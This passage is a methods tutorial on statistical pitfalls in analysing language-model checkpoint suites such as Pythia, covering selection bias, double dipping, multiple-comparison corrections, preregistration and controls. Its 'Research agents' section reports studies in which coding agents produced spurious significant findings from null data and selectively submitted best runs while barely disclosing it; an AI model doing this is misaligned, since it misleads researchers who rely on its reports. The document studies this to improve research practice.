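- $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

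Gelman and Loken believe that most researchers run a single analysis, $T(y;\phi(y))$, in which the analytic choices $\phi$ depend on the data $y$. When criticised for this, researchers think they are being accused of fishing for results and reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is an experiment on extrasensory perception. Students guessed the future position of erotic pictures on a screen better than chance, but not that of other pictures. The experimenter replied to critics that earlier studies had led him to expect this result. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but worse-than-chance guessing would also have fitted the theory, since arousal could have interfered with the guesses. Checkpoint comparisons can have the same problem. A fall at layer 9, a rise at layer 9 or a shift from layer 9 to layer 8 would each seem to support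 the single hypothesis that late training reorganises grammar in the middle layers.

Anyone who reports a p-value is already making a claim about what would have happened with other data. Readers can therefore judge a paper by tests that nobody ran, though this may seem unfair and they admit it's somewhat paradoxical.

Researchers may fish for results on purpose more often than some writers assume. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to forming a hypothesis after seeing the results. They see the same danger in machine learning when people try different training settings until they get the result they want.

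Choosing comparisons after seeing the results matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. It hardly matters for a jump as large as the one that relabelling the Othello boards produced.

### Picking two of ten seeds

Comparisons between runs have the same problem. PolyPythias offers ten seeds at each size. Suppose a score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and follows a normal distribution. The difference between two seeds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so two seeds picked at random differ on average by

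$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

The highest and lowest of the ten scores differ by 3.08σ on average. If σ is 2 points of accuracy, the average gap is 6.2 points for that pair and 2.3 points for a randomly chosen pair, although all ten runs followed the same recipe.

If a researcher tests the best and worst runs as though she had picked them blindly, she'll get a significant difference at the 5% level about 63% of the time. Comparing these runs is still a sensible way to get ideas about what makes a run go well, but they will differ in many other ways too, most of them unrelated to the score.

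### Why the effect shrinks the next time

Choosthe largest effect after seeing the results inflates its measured size as well as its significance. Suppose accuracy really falls by 1 point at each of twelve layers, and each measured drop has a standard error of 1 point. The largest of twelve independent errors averages 1.63 standard errors, so the largest measured drop averages 2.63 points. If a researcher measures that layer again on fresh data, the drop averages 1 point, because she picked the layer partly for its error and the new measurement has a new error.

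Usually the layers do differ. If their true effects vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measurement $x$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu).$$

When a measurement is repeated, a result's excess over the average shrinks by half if the error is as large as the real differences, but hardly at all if the error is small.

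Selecting results by a significance threshold also inflates estimates. If the true effect equals one standard error, a measurement exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only about 17% of the time. The measurements that exceed it average about two and a half times the true effect.

Sorting components by their starting value creates a less obvious version of the problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which neurons show no average response to a treatment. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of these neurons had only seemed quiet because of measurement error, and they would have seemed to recover without any treatment. Similarly, if a researcher ranks attention heads by their importance at step 10,000, the strongest heads will appear to weaken by step 143,000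 and the weakest to strengthen, even if no head has changed.

### Double dipping

Double dipping is neuroscientists' term for using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis biased by its own selection step in 57 papers, and couldn't tell in another 20. They don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the faulty analysis.

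The distortion can be very large. In one experiment, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the data to pick out the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did just as well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. The classifier could still recognise the type of object about 75% of the time, so part of the original result was real.

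People who train probes know not to test them on the training examples. The brain-imaging analysis followed that rule but still failed, because the voxel selection had already used the test half. Someone makes the same mistake when they train probes at twelve layers, pick the best one on the test set and report its score on that set, or when they rank heads by the effect of ablating them on 200 prompts and then report the effect of ablating the top five on the same prompts.

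Bias remains even if the selected part does what the researcher thinks. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by searching for places where the response to A exceeds the response to D, correcting properly for the number of places searched. Then they tested whether the region responds more to A than to B. A sound test should find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs found a difference in 20 of 100. At the region's edge, the search was more likely to include a voxel if noise had raised its response to A.

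Using data twice isn't always wrong, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to claims that it is. Kriegeskorte and colleagues themselves make an exception for selection that is independent of the test. Let $a$ and $b$ be a layer's measured accuracy at the early and the late checkpoint, and suppose she picks the layer with the highest sum and tests the difference. For the errors in these measurements,

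$$\text{Cov}(a+b,\; b-a) = \text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(a),$$

which is zero if both accuracies are equally noisy. If the errors are also normally distributed, picking a layer by its sum doesn't bias the difference. But if the late accuracy is noisier, the layers with the highest sums will tend to be those with a lucky late score, and the bias returns.

### Many prompts don't replace many runs

A researcher can also overstate her evidence by counting prompts as if they were training runs. Suppose each condition has $k$ runs and each run answers $n$ prompts. Let $s_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the true score between runs, and $s_{\text{prompt}}$ that of single answers within a run. The average score of one run has variance $s_{\text{run}}^2 + s_{\text{prompt}}^2/n$, and averaging over $k$ runs divides this by $k$:

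$$\text{Var} = \frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{kn}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the term that contains $n$. Suppose accuracy is around 80%, so right-or-wrong answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, and runs vary by 2 points.

| Runs, $k$ | Prompts per run, $n$ | $s_{\text{run}}^2/k$ | $s_{\text{prompt}}^2/(kn)$ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.37 |
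| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.16 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.0016 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

With one run and 10,000 prompts, someone who accounts only for variation between prompts will report a standard error of 0.4 points, but the true standard error is five times as large. Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over ten runs reduces the true standard error to 0.75 points.

Now compare two conditions that don't differ at all, with one run and 10,000 prompts each. Going by the prompts alone, she'll call any gap above 1.1 points significant. Two runs differ by that much about 70% of the time, so her test has an error rate of 70% instead of 5%, and adding prompts makes it worse. (The formula assumes that each run gets its own prompts. If both runs answer the same ones, the prompts' difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the variation between runs doesn't.)

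Real variation can be much larger than 2 points. Across Dahiya and Blondin's nine runs of Pythia-160M, each run's lowest accuracy on the two-name task fell within a range of about 22 points. The range of nine normally distributed values averages about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is roughly 7 points.

Checkpoints from a single training run aren't separate runs. An effect that appears at steps 141,000, 142,000 and 143,000 has been measured three times in the same model.

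### The 48 cells of *Lagged Coupling*

Several of these problems occur in *Lagged Coupling*, the study whose hash gate rejected faulty Pythia-2.8B files. Xun asked whether a direction from which a probe can read the answer also steers the model towards that answer, and when in training it begins to do so. The study covers six sizes of Pythia from 160M to 12B, eight checkpoints of each, and four families of tasks. In one family, the only difficulty is the form of the answer. The other three add distracting cues, a strong habitual answer, or related but wrong material.

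Xun measured how readable the answer is inside the model by the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The same statistic for the model's own answer score showed how much the output reveals. To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, measured the change $e$ in the answer score and compared it with the changes from random directions of the same length:

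$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}.$$

Probes read the answer almost perfectly at every size from step 1,000 on, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The output caught up much later. In the 12B model its AUROC was 0.524 at step 1,000, hardly better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering mostly had no detectable effect. These are the z-scores, with a positive score where the push helped more than random directions did:

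| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.00 | −0.36 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | +0.25 | +1.21 | −0.91 | +0.80 | **+2.49** |
| 16,000 | +0.20 | −0.03 | +1.38 | +0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | +0.55 | +1.17 | +0.13 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +1.04 |
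| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | +1.22 | +0.97 | −0.56 | +0.45 | −0.56 |

Five of the 48 cells lie beyond ±2. With independent cells and no real effects, the average would be 2.2, and five or more would turn up about 7% of the time. Only the 12B model at step 8,000 is on the positive side, with 2.49. A single null cell reaches that score with probability 0.00639, so the chance that at least one of 48 does is

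$$1 - (1 - 0.00639)^{48} \approx 0.26.$$

This assumes that null scores follow a standard normal distribution. From step 4,000 on, the scores scatter somewhat less (their root mean square is 0.79), which would make a score of 2.49 more unusual. But no cell's effect exceeds 0.016 in answer score, which is less than half the median effect of a random push in the 12B model (0.0328). The two figures may come from pushes of different strengths or from different checkpoints, but as published they are hard to reconcile with a score of 2.49.

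Xun had also measured this cell on a separate set of prompts and got 2.04, so the result is probably not a quirk of the prompts. But both scores come from the same weights, and there is only one 12B run on this data.

Xun had registered the grid, the measures and the thresholds beforehand, and had ruled out changing them or adding seeds later. Without these rules, it would have been tempting to present this cell as evidence that large models become steerable at step 8,000. Xun instead agrees that the cell may be noise and makes no claim about its timing.

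The registered hypotheses instead concerned whether the onset of these abilities shifts with model size and whether their development follows a consistent direction during training. Neither question was settled. For size, the slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. For training time, the results favoured one hypothesis in three models and were inconclusive in three others, short of the required majority. Xun could not call the results a law under the rules, because both questions were still open. A repeat on OLMo-2 found the same pattern, but less strongly, and it covered only two model sizes. Under the rules, a verdict based on fewer than three sizes could be no stronger than "weak".

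One registered analysis came out positive. Larger models seemed harder to steer away from their habitual answers, with an interval from 0.00062 to 0.291. Xun calls the sign unambiguous, which is too strong for an interval that starts so close to zero.

Xun also hypothesises that steering works briefly while the model is changing how it uses the answer, and that the negative cells fit the same idea with the sign reversed. But an idea that fits large effects in both directions would have fitted many other grids. It also doesn't fit the 2.8B model very well, because that model's output AUROC was still near chance at steps 1,000 and 2,000, where its two negative cells are, and began to climb only by step 8,000.

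### Are the four negative cells real?

Xun thinks the four negative cells are more than noise because they share a sign and all occur in the first 2,000 steps. This argument holds up if the cells are independent. Four or more scores below −2 would appear in about 2% of null grids, and four such cells scattered at random would all land in the first two rows only 0.25% of the time. Since Xun noticed the cluster after seeing the results, we should also count patterns that would have looked just as striking. Including four positive cells raises the first figure to about 5%, and including other pairs of neighbouring rows raises the second to at most 1.8%.

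All twelve scores at steps 1,000 and 2,000 in the table are negative, which is better evidence than these four cells. If each sign were a fair coin flip, the chance that at least one pair of neighbouring rows would have the same sign in all twelve scores would be at most 14/4,096, or 0.3%.

However, the twelve cells aren't twelve separate experiments. They are two checkpoints from each of six runs, all six runs read the same text in the same order, and Xun gave them all the same families of tasks. The twelve scores average −1.39. If every pair of them has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of this average is

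$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 11\rho}{12}}.$$

The average is 4.8 standard errors below zero if the correlation is 0, 2.7 if it is 0.2, and 1.9 if it is 0.5. Xun doesn't report the correlation. It seems small, because the averages in the later rows scatter about as much as those of independent cells would. But there are only six of those rows, and the models may behave more alike early in training.

There is decent evidence that pushing along the probe's direction tended to backfire early in these six runs. The evidence that any one of the four cells is special is much weaker. The six runs can't show whether the tendency would hold with a different data order, because they all used the same one.

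### One suite, many research groups

The 48 cells in Xun's grid can be counted, but nobody knows how many tests people have run on Pythia. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that tests by different teams can belong to one family, meaning a set of tests that should share an error rate. Suppose one researcher tests two relationships in a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. If she corrects for running two tests by halving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, she has one finding. If two researchers instead run one test each and use the 0.05 threshold, they have two findings from the same data. Thompson, Wright and colleagues argue that neither a delay between tests nor a change of author justifies this difference, because a team could then avoid correction by waiting or by dividing the tests among colleagues.

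Thompson and colleagues tried this on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. They tested each of 68 measures of cortical thickness against each of 182 measures of behaviour, for a total of 12,376 tests. Correcting for all of them together left 2 findings. When they treated each behaviour as a separate paper that corrects only for its own 68 tests, they got 30 or 44 findings, depending on the correction method, and about 30 of these papers would have had a positive finding to report. Nobody knows the true relationships in these data, but the researchers think most of the additional findings are false positives.

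If twenty groups each test PolyPythias for one effect that doesn't exist, using a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one group finds it is 64%. Groups that find nothing often won't publish, so later readers can't correct for their tests. How far this applies to a checkpoint suite depends on which tests count as a family and should be corrected together, which Thompson and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. Studies of gender bias and of how models copy names address different questions. The worry is greater when several groups search the same runs for similar things, such as the step at which some ability appears.

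Sharing weights also makes agreement between papers look like stronger evidence than it is. If a published run has an odd attention head by chance, every group that loads the run can find it. For example, Dahiya and Blondin agree with Tigges and colleagues on when the head that suppresses the repeated name appears, but both teams studied the original Pythia runs.

### Research agents

AI agents that write and run code can now do much of a reanalysis without help, and they make it easy to try thousands of comparisons. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. The share of reports containing a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the highest-scoring agent, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request more or less invited selection,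 so these rates don't apply to an agent that carries out a fully specified analysis.

Because an agent is a program, the team could also rerun it from scratch on many subsamples of the data and check whether its choice of analysis depended on the result. Gelman and Loken could only argue about what human researchers would have done with other data. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the analysis came out significant. A significant result that should arise by chance 5% of the time would then make up about 12% of the cases in which the agent reports that analysis. On data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this didn't fix the error rate, because the set of tests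 they corrected for also depended on the data.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an example closer to checkpoint research, from an evaluation called InnovationEval. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task. Chance alone can produce such an improvement, since the best of ten equally good runs averages 1.54 standard deviations above their mean.

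AI agents can reach opposite conclusions from the same data without making errors. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas analysed the same data and often disagreed, mostly because they had explored and reported different defensible analyses. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams of different ideologies. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the newest models seem to resist being steered by personas in this way.

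The evidence is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which the evaluators read the agents' raw model calls and all the code they had committed. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more appealing claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, though some collaborators thought they did so too early. The evaluators could check for hidden experiments only because they had the complete logs, since a finished paper rarely shows how many comparisons its author tried.

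## Analysing checkpoints whose results are partly known

The researcher who noticed the drop at layer 9 can't make later choices as if she hadn't seen it. She can still learn more from the same suite, as long as readers can tell which results she knew when she made each choice. To make that possible, she has to write a few things down before she loads another file.

### The record of prior knowledge

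AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps research plans, begins its form by asking whether any data exist yet. The answer should ideally be no, according to van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*. For a published checkpoint suite it is always yes, so it's more useful to ask which results each member of the team has seen. Her record might look like this (the details are invented):

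| Who | What they saw | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Probe accuracy at all twelve layers, seeds 1 to 3, steps 10,000 and 143,000 | Choice of layer, steps and direction |
| Researcher | The PolyPythias paper and its benchmark scores for every seed | Which seeds she calls odd |
| Colleague | A plot for the original Pythia-160M (seed 0), where he told her layer 9 "also dips" | Whether seed 0 is fresh evidence |
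| AI coding agent | The cached activations of seeds 1 to 3, and perhaps published Pythia results in its training data | Any analysis it suggests |

People tend to forget the third row. She never saw the plot, but she knows what it showed, so she can no longer use seed 0 to test her hypothesis.

Readers have to trust the researcher's record of what she had already opened, since anyone can download the weights without leaving a public trace. A time stamp shows when she wrote the plan but not what she had opened before then. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could "preregister" a finished study.

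### The question, the eligible checkpoints and the primary comparison

She knows how accurate the probes are at steps 10,000 and 143,000, but not at the steps in between. Suppose she wants to know whether the drop in accuracy is a lasting change or appears only because of the two checkpoints she compared. Before loading any others, she states that question, the checkpoints she could use to answer it, and the one comparison that she will base her answer on.

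A rule is better than a list for defining the eligible checkpoints, because readers can check whether she followed it. Her rule could be every checkpoint of seeds 1 to 3 between steps 20,000 and 130,000 that passes the digest checks. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used such a rule to reanalyse scores that others had released for sparse autoencoder features. For one model, Chen took every feature among the first 1,200 that had a stored scoring run. Only 12 did, but they were much more convincing than 12 features picked by hand would have been.

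The researcher picked layer 9 because its accuracy looked high at step 10,000 and low at step 143,000, so measurement error probably made the first value too high and the second too low. If she now plots the whole curve, part of the fall will appear to happen right at its two ends. Using steps 20,000 and 130,000 for the primary comparison avoids this, because she hasn't seen the results at either step.

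She should record the time of any later change to this comparison. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Passos (2026) tested whether a small coding agent solves more tasks if the program running it keeps reminding it of its last finding. Passos finalised the main test five minutes before committing the first results, and reports this as a deviation from the original plan. That gap is uncomfortably short, but readers know about it only because Passos logged the time of every change.

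### Reserving seeds, steps or prompts

The claim she hopes to make determines which data she should leave unopened. She can use reserved prompts to test whether a result depends on the particular sentences she used, and reserved steps to test whether it is confined to one or two checkpoints. To test whether it holds beyond the three runs, she needs reserved seeds. She therefore leaves seeds 4 to 9 alone, although including them now would make every estimate more precise.

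It helps to have the software enforce this. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) examines small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. In its later studies, the loading program opened a test set only if the final evaluation script requested it and the registered plan was committed and unmodified. Such a lock is easy to bypass when the weights are public, but it stops a researcher, or an AI agent told to "use all available seeds", from opening the reserved runs by accident.

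### Logging every analysis

The log should have an entry for every analysis that produced a result, with the date, commit, checkpoints, comparison and outcome. If the researcher drops an analysis, she adds the reason and whether she had already seen the result. Chen, for example, reports discarding a first set of text extracts, before scoring any of them, because the strongest activations clustered near the ends of the extracts.

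Passos lists all 23 post hoc tests with their p-values. Five are below 0.05. The smallest, 0.0088, comes from 16 tasks on one cloud service, where six runs with the reminder leaked raw reasoning text into their output and no run without it did. Reported alone, this result would look like a side effect of the reminder. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 23 tests, it requires a p-value below 0.0022, and none of the five meets it. Passos had also written this hypothesis into code and tested it on 32 tasks on another service, where five runs leaked with the reminder and five without.

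### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests to at most $\alpha$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $\alpha/(m-i+1)$, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It is at least as powerful as Bonferroni's correction and works however the tests depend on one another.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It finds the largest $k$ for which

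$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest p-values, where $q$ is the share of false positives she is willing to tolerate. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Chen's study provides a small set of comparisons for trying out p-value adjustments. Chen had a model use a four-level scale to rate how well each token fits an explanation, and compared five other ways of asking with this one. An adjusted p-value can be compared directly with 0.05.

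| Way of asking | p | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, token's text left out | 0.00000036 | × 5 = 0.0000018 | × 5/1 = 0.0000018 |
| Four levels, token's text left out | 0.0000020 | × 4 = 0.0000080 | × 5/2 = 0.0000050 |
| Ten numbers, with the key given once | 0.0014 | × 3 = 0.0042 | × 5/3 = 0.0023 |
| Ten levels | 0.044 | × 2 = 0.088 | × 5/4 = 0.055 |
| Two levels | 0.39 | × 1 = 0.39 | × 5/5 = 0.39 |

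Four of the differences are significant before correction, and three remain significant after either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chen reports only the Holm values, which differ slightly from those here because they come from unrounded p-values. If the fourth p-value had been 0.035, that difference would have been significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction (0.044) but not after Holm (0.070).

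Holm suits a handful of comparisons that a paper will report one by one. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening. If she tests 144 attention heads to choose some for closer study, it doesn't matter much if one in ten of the chosen heads is a fluke. Both methods need the full list of tests, including the ones she dropped, which is another reason to keep the log.

### A permutation test on the largest change

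Neighbouring layers tend to move together, and Holm's correction can't take advantage of that. A permutation test can, because it measures how large the biggest change in the whole grid tends to be when nothing real is happening. For her twelve layers it works like this:

1. In each seed, subtract the early accuracy from the late accuracy at every layer.
2. Average the changes over the seeds and note the largest average in absolute size, $M$.
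3. Reverse the signs of all twelve changes in some of the seeds and compute $M$ again. Do this for every possible choice of seeds.
4. The p-value is the share of all these versions, including the original, in which $M$ is at least as large as it was in the real data.

Flipping the sign of a seed's changes at all layers together preserves the correlation between layers. The test assumes that, if there was no real effect, a rise and a fall of the same size were equally likely in each seed. If accuracy drifts down slightly at every layer, the test may detect that drift. A researcher who wants to test whether one layer stands out should first subtract each seed's average change across layers.

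With $n$ seeds there are $2^n$ versions. Reversing every seed leaves $M$ unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than $2/2^n$. The minimum is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.031 for six and 0.002 for ten. The drop at layer 9 therefore can't be significant under this test with seeds 1 to 3, however large it is. She could get much lower p-values by permuting prompts instead, but they would apply only to those three models.

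### Reporting every defensible specification

Corrections for multiple comparisons account for the number of tests, but they don't show whether a result depends on how the researcher measured it. To check this, the researcher can run a multiverse analysis, which means listing every reasonable way to carry out the analysis, running them all and reporting all the results.

Passos's second outcome shows how much this can matter. The agent's program shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and Passos counted how many actions the agent repeated per shortening. With the reminder, this rate was 8.54 higher on one cloud service and 4.45 lower on the other. A few runs got stuck submitting the same solution hundreds of times. Excluding those repeats, the differences were +0.21 and −2.26. By reporting only one of these four numbers, someone could have claimed either that the reminder causes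 repetition or that it prevents it. The registered analysis, which pooled both services, found a difference of +0.30, with an interval from −4.50 to +5.98.

For the probe, she could combine two sets of prompts, two metrics, two baselines and two rules for excluding seeds, which gives 16 specifications per layer. She should run them at all twelve layers, for a total of 192, because if she ran them only at layer 9, the luck that led her to choose that layer would bias all 16 results.

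The 16 specifications all use the same three runs, so a fall in layer 9 accuracy in every one would not be 16 independent confirmations. The share of significant specifications isn't a p-value, but she can get one by repeating the whole multiverse on each sign-reversed version of the data and comparing the results. She also has to decide which specifications are defensible, because including a few insensitive metrics can hide a real effect.

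### Controls

The usual control for a probe is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its accuracy on new text falls to chance. A stricter version gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words. This would be useful at layer 9, because if such a probe also gets worse between the two steps, individual words have become harder to identify from that layer and the finding may have little to do with grammar.

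An untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the input alone. Modgil's untrained network tracked the fluid's energy with a correlation of 0.948, because energy is half the mean square of the velocities the network receives as input. A trained network that tracks energy just as well therefore hasn't necessarily learned any physics.

Another option is to compare a condition with itself. Passos ran the agent twice without the reminder on 48 tasks, and 9 tasks were solved in only one of the two runs. For checkpoints, the equivalent is to compare two seeds at the same step.

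Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, explain how a shuffled control can mislead. They studied models that predict from tables and that also receive information about what the columns mean. Researchers often scramble this information, see the predictions get worse and conclude that it was helping. But scrambled information can do harm of its own:

$$\text{real} - \text{scrambled} = (\text{real} - \text{neutral}) + (\text{neutral} - \text{scrambled}).$$

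The benefit of real column names is measured by comparing them with neutral labels that have no meaning. On a credit-risk dataset, a language model's AUROC was 0.066 higher with the real names than with shuffled ones, but 0.003 lower than with neutral labels. The real names hadn't helped, and the shuffled ones had confused the model. On a banking dataset, the comparison with shuffled names hid a benefit. The real names scored 0.032 lower than the shuffled ones, but 0.089 higher than neutral labels. Sheem and colleagues found 18 explicit claims of benefit in nine published studies, only one of which had a control that clearly isolated the benefit.

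The same problem arises in activation patching. If accuracy falls after a researcher patches an attention head, the model uses that head's output, but accuracy may have fallen because the patch supplied wrong information. The researcher should also try patching in the head's average output, which is closer to a neutral reference.

### Intervals for specifications that nobody registered

Researchers think of some analyses only after seeing the data, and economists have a method for correcting a few of these. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, ask the researcher to describe the deviation set, which is the set of all results that would have led her to report the extra estimate. They then compute a confidence interval that contains the true value 95% of the time among those results, rather than among all possible results.

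Suppose a researcher with plenty of seeds finds that accuracy at one layer fell by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1 point. She reports that layer because it changed the most, and the runner-up changed by 2 points. If the layers' errors are independent, she would have reported this layer only if its change exceeded 2 points in either direction. The corrected estimate is the true fall $\mu$ for which her result would be exactly in the middle of what she could have reported:

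$$P_\mu\big(X \ge 2.5 \,\big|\, |X| \ge 2\big) = \tfrac12.$$

This gives $\mu \approx 1.4$. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 in the same calculation gives an interval from −0.4 to 4.3 points, while the ordinary interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The corrected interval includes zero, so the correction removes the evidence for a fall. If the layer had fallen by 5 points, the correction would have changed almost nothing, because 5 is far from the cut-off.

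The method assumes that the estimates are approximately normal and that the researcher knows how they vary together, or can estimate this well from a large sample. Three seeds are far too few to estimate it for twelve layers. She also has to describe the deviation set accurately. If she would just as readily have reported a shift from layer 9 to layer 8, the set above is wrong. Sarfati and Vilfort show that it is enough to describe only part of the set near the actual result, though this widens the intervals, and suggest trying several plausible sets.

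A deviation from the analysis plan needs no correction if a researcher would have made it whatever the results, such as dropping step 116,000 of Pythia-1B because the file is faulty. It also needs none if she chose the new analysis using independent data, which is why reserving seeds works.

### Labelling claims

Modgil tags every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. A confirmatory result comes from a rule that Modgil committed before opening the sealed data, and it can be primary, secondary or descriptive. A primary result decides the verdict, a secondary result has a stated rule but doesn't affect the verdict, and a descriptive result has no rule. Without this distinction, researchers could register thirty outcomes and put the best one in the abstract.

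Sheem and colleagues label analyses by when they fixed the design.

| Label | When they fixed the design | Example for the layer 9 question |
|---|---|---|
| Prespecified | Before the comparison | Steps 20,000 and 130,000 |
| Frozen extension | After earlier results but before its own | The same test on OLMo, added once the Pythia result is in |
| Post-result | After seeing relevant results | Layer 9 against layer 8, once both curves are on the screen |
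| Retrospective | Applied to results that somebody had already released | Re-scoring the stored PolyPythias evaluations |

The second label covers a common case that does not fit well under three tags. Passos found 8.3 points in favour of the reminder on the first 48 tasks, then registered 50 more and found 10.0 points against it. The second test was sound because its rules came before its results. But Passos might not have run it if the first had come out differently, and so treats the combined figure of −1.0 points as secondary. The retrospective label can overlap with the others, because someone can plan a test in advance and run it on old results.

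Modgil defines a comparison as post hoc if someone chooses it after seeing its results, even if the data are confirmatory. Suppose a researcher opens seeds 4 to 9 and the prediction about layer 9 fails, but accuracy at layer 6 rises in all six. The seeds were fresh and the plan was registered, but the plan covered only the layer 9 prediction, so the rise at layer 6 is a new hypothesis that those six seeds can't test. If the eleven other layers are independent, accuracy in at least one of them would move the same way in all six seeds about 29% of the time by chance alone.

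### *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*

Chen's study is a good example of a reanalysis that separates these categories. It concerns automated interpretability, in which one language model writes an explanation of what a feature responds to and a second model, the scorer, tests it. In a common version of the test, the scorer reads the explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, then classifies the marked tokens as fitting the explanation or not. Neuronpedia, a public website about the internals of language models, stores many such tests. Chen asked whether anyone could do well on these tests without reading the explanation.

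For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, most texts in which the feature is active are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token. A rule that labels a case true whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false cases) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had been given the explanations.

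The first of these numbers depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia had kept only the texts and verdicts. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code without knowing for certain which version had produced the originals. If the marks in the false cases were in random places, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers in only 523 of 1,001 runs. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this problem, because the stored activations determine how many there were. It scores 0.969 and is the stronger evidence.

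Other parts of the study concern simulation, where a model uses the explanation to predict how active a feature or neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Chen used a commercial model called Jev for this, and for 400 neurons compared its predictions with GPT-4 predictions that OpenAI had released.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
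| Ninth-token rule, 500 features | Registered | 0.979 against 0.838 |
| Same rule, marks of the false cases placed at random | Post hoc | 0.880 against 0.838 |
| Do centred texts change the ranking of features? | Registered | Not shown |
| Do centred texts raise scores? | Post hoc | Higher for 44 of 49 features |
| Jev against GPT-4, 400 neurons | Registered after a pilot on 40 of them | 0.197 against 0.160 |
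| Where Jev's lead comes from | Post hoc | Mostly from telling active passages from inactive ones |
| A rule that bets on the first five passages in each file | Post hoc | 0.227 against GPT-4's 0.160 |

The third row is probably the most important result, because people use these scores to compare features. Chen had decided beforehand to claim harm only if scores on the centred texts correlated more strongly with the position cue than with scores on ordinary text. The correlations were 0.512 with the cue and 0.732 with the ordinary-text scores, so by that rule the test did not show that the cue reorders the features, though with one scorer and 49 features it did not rule this out.

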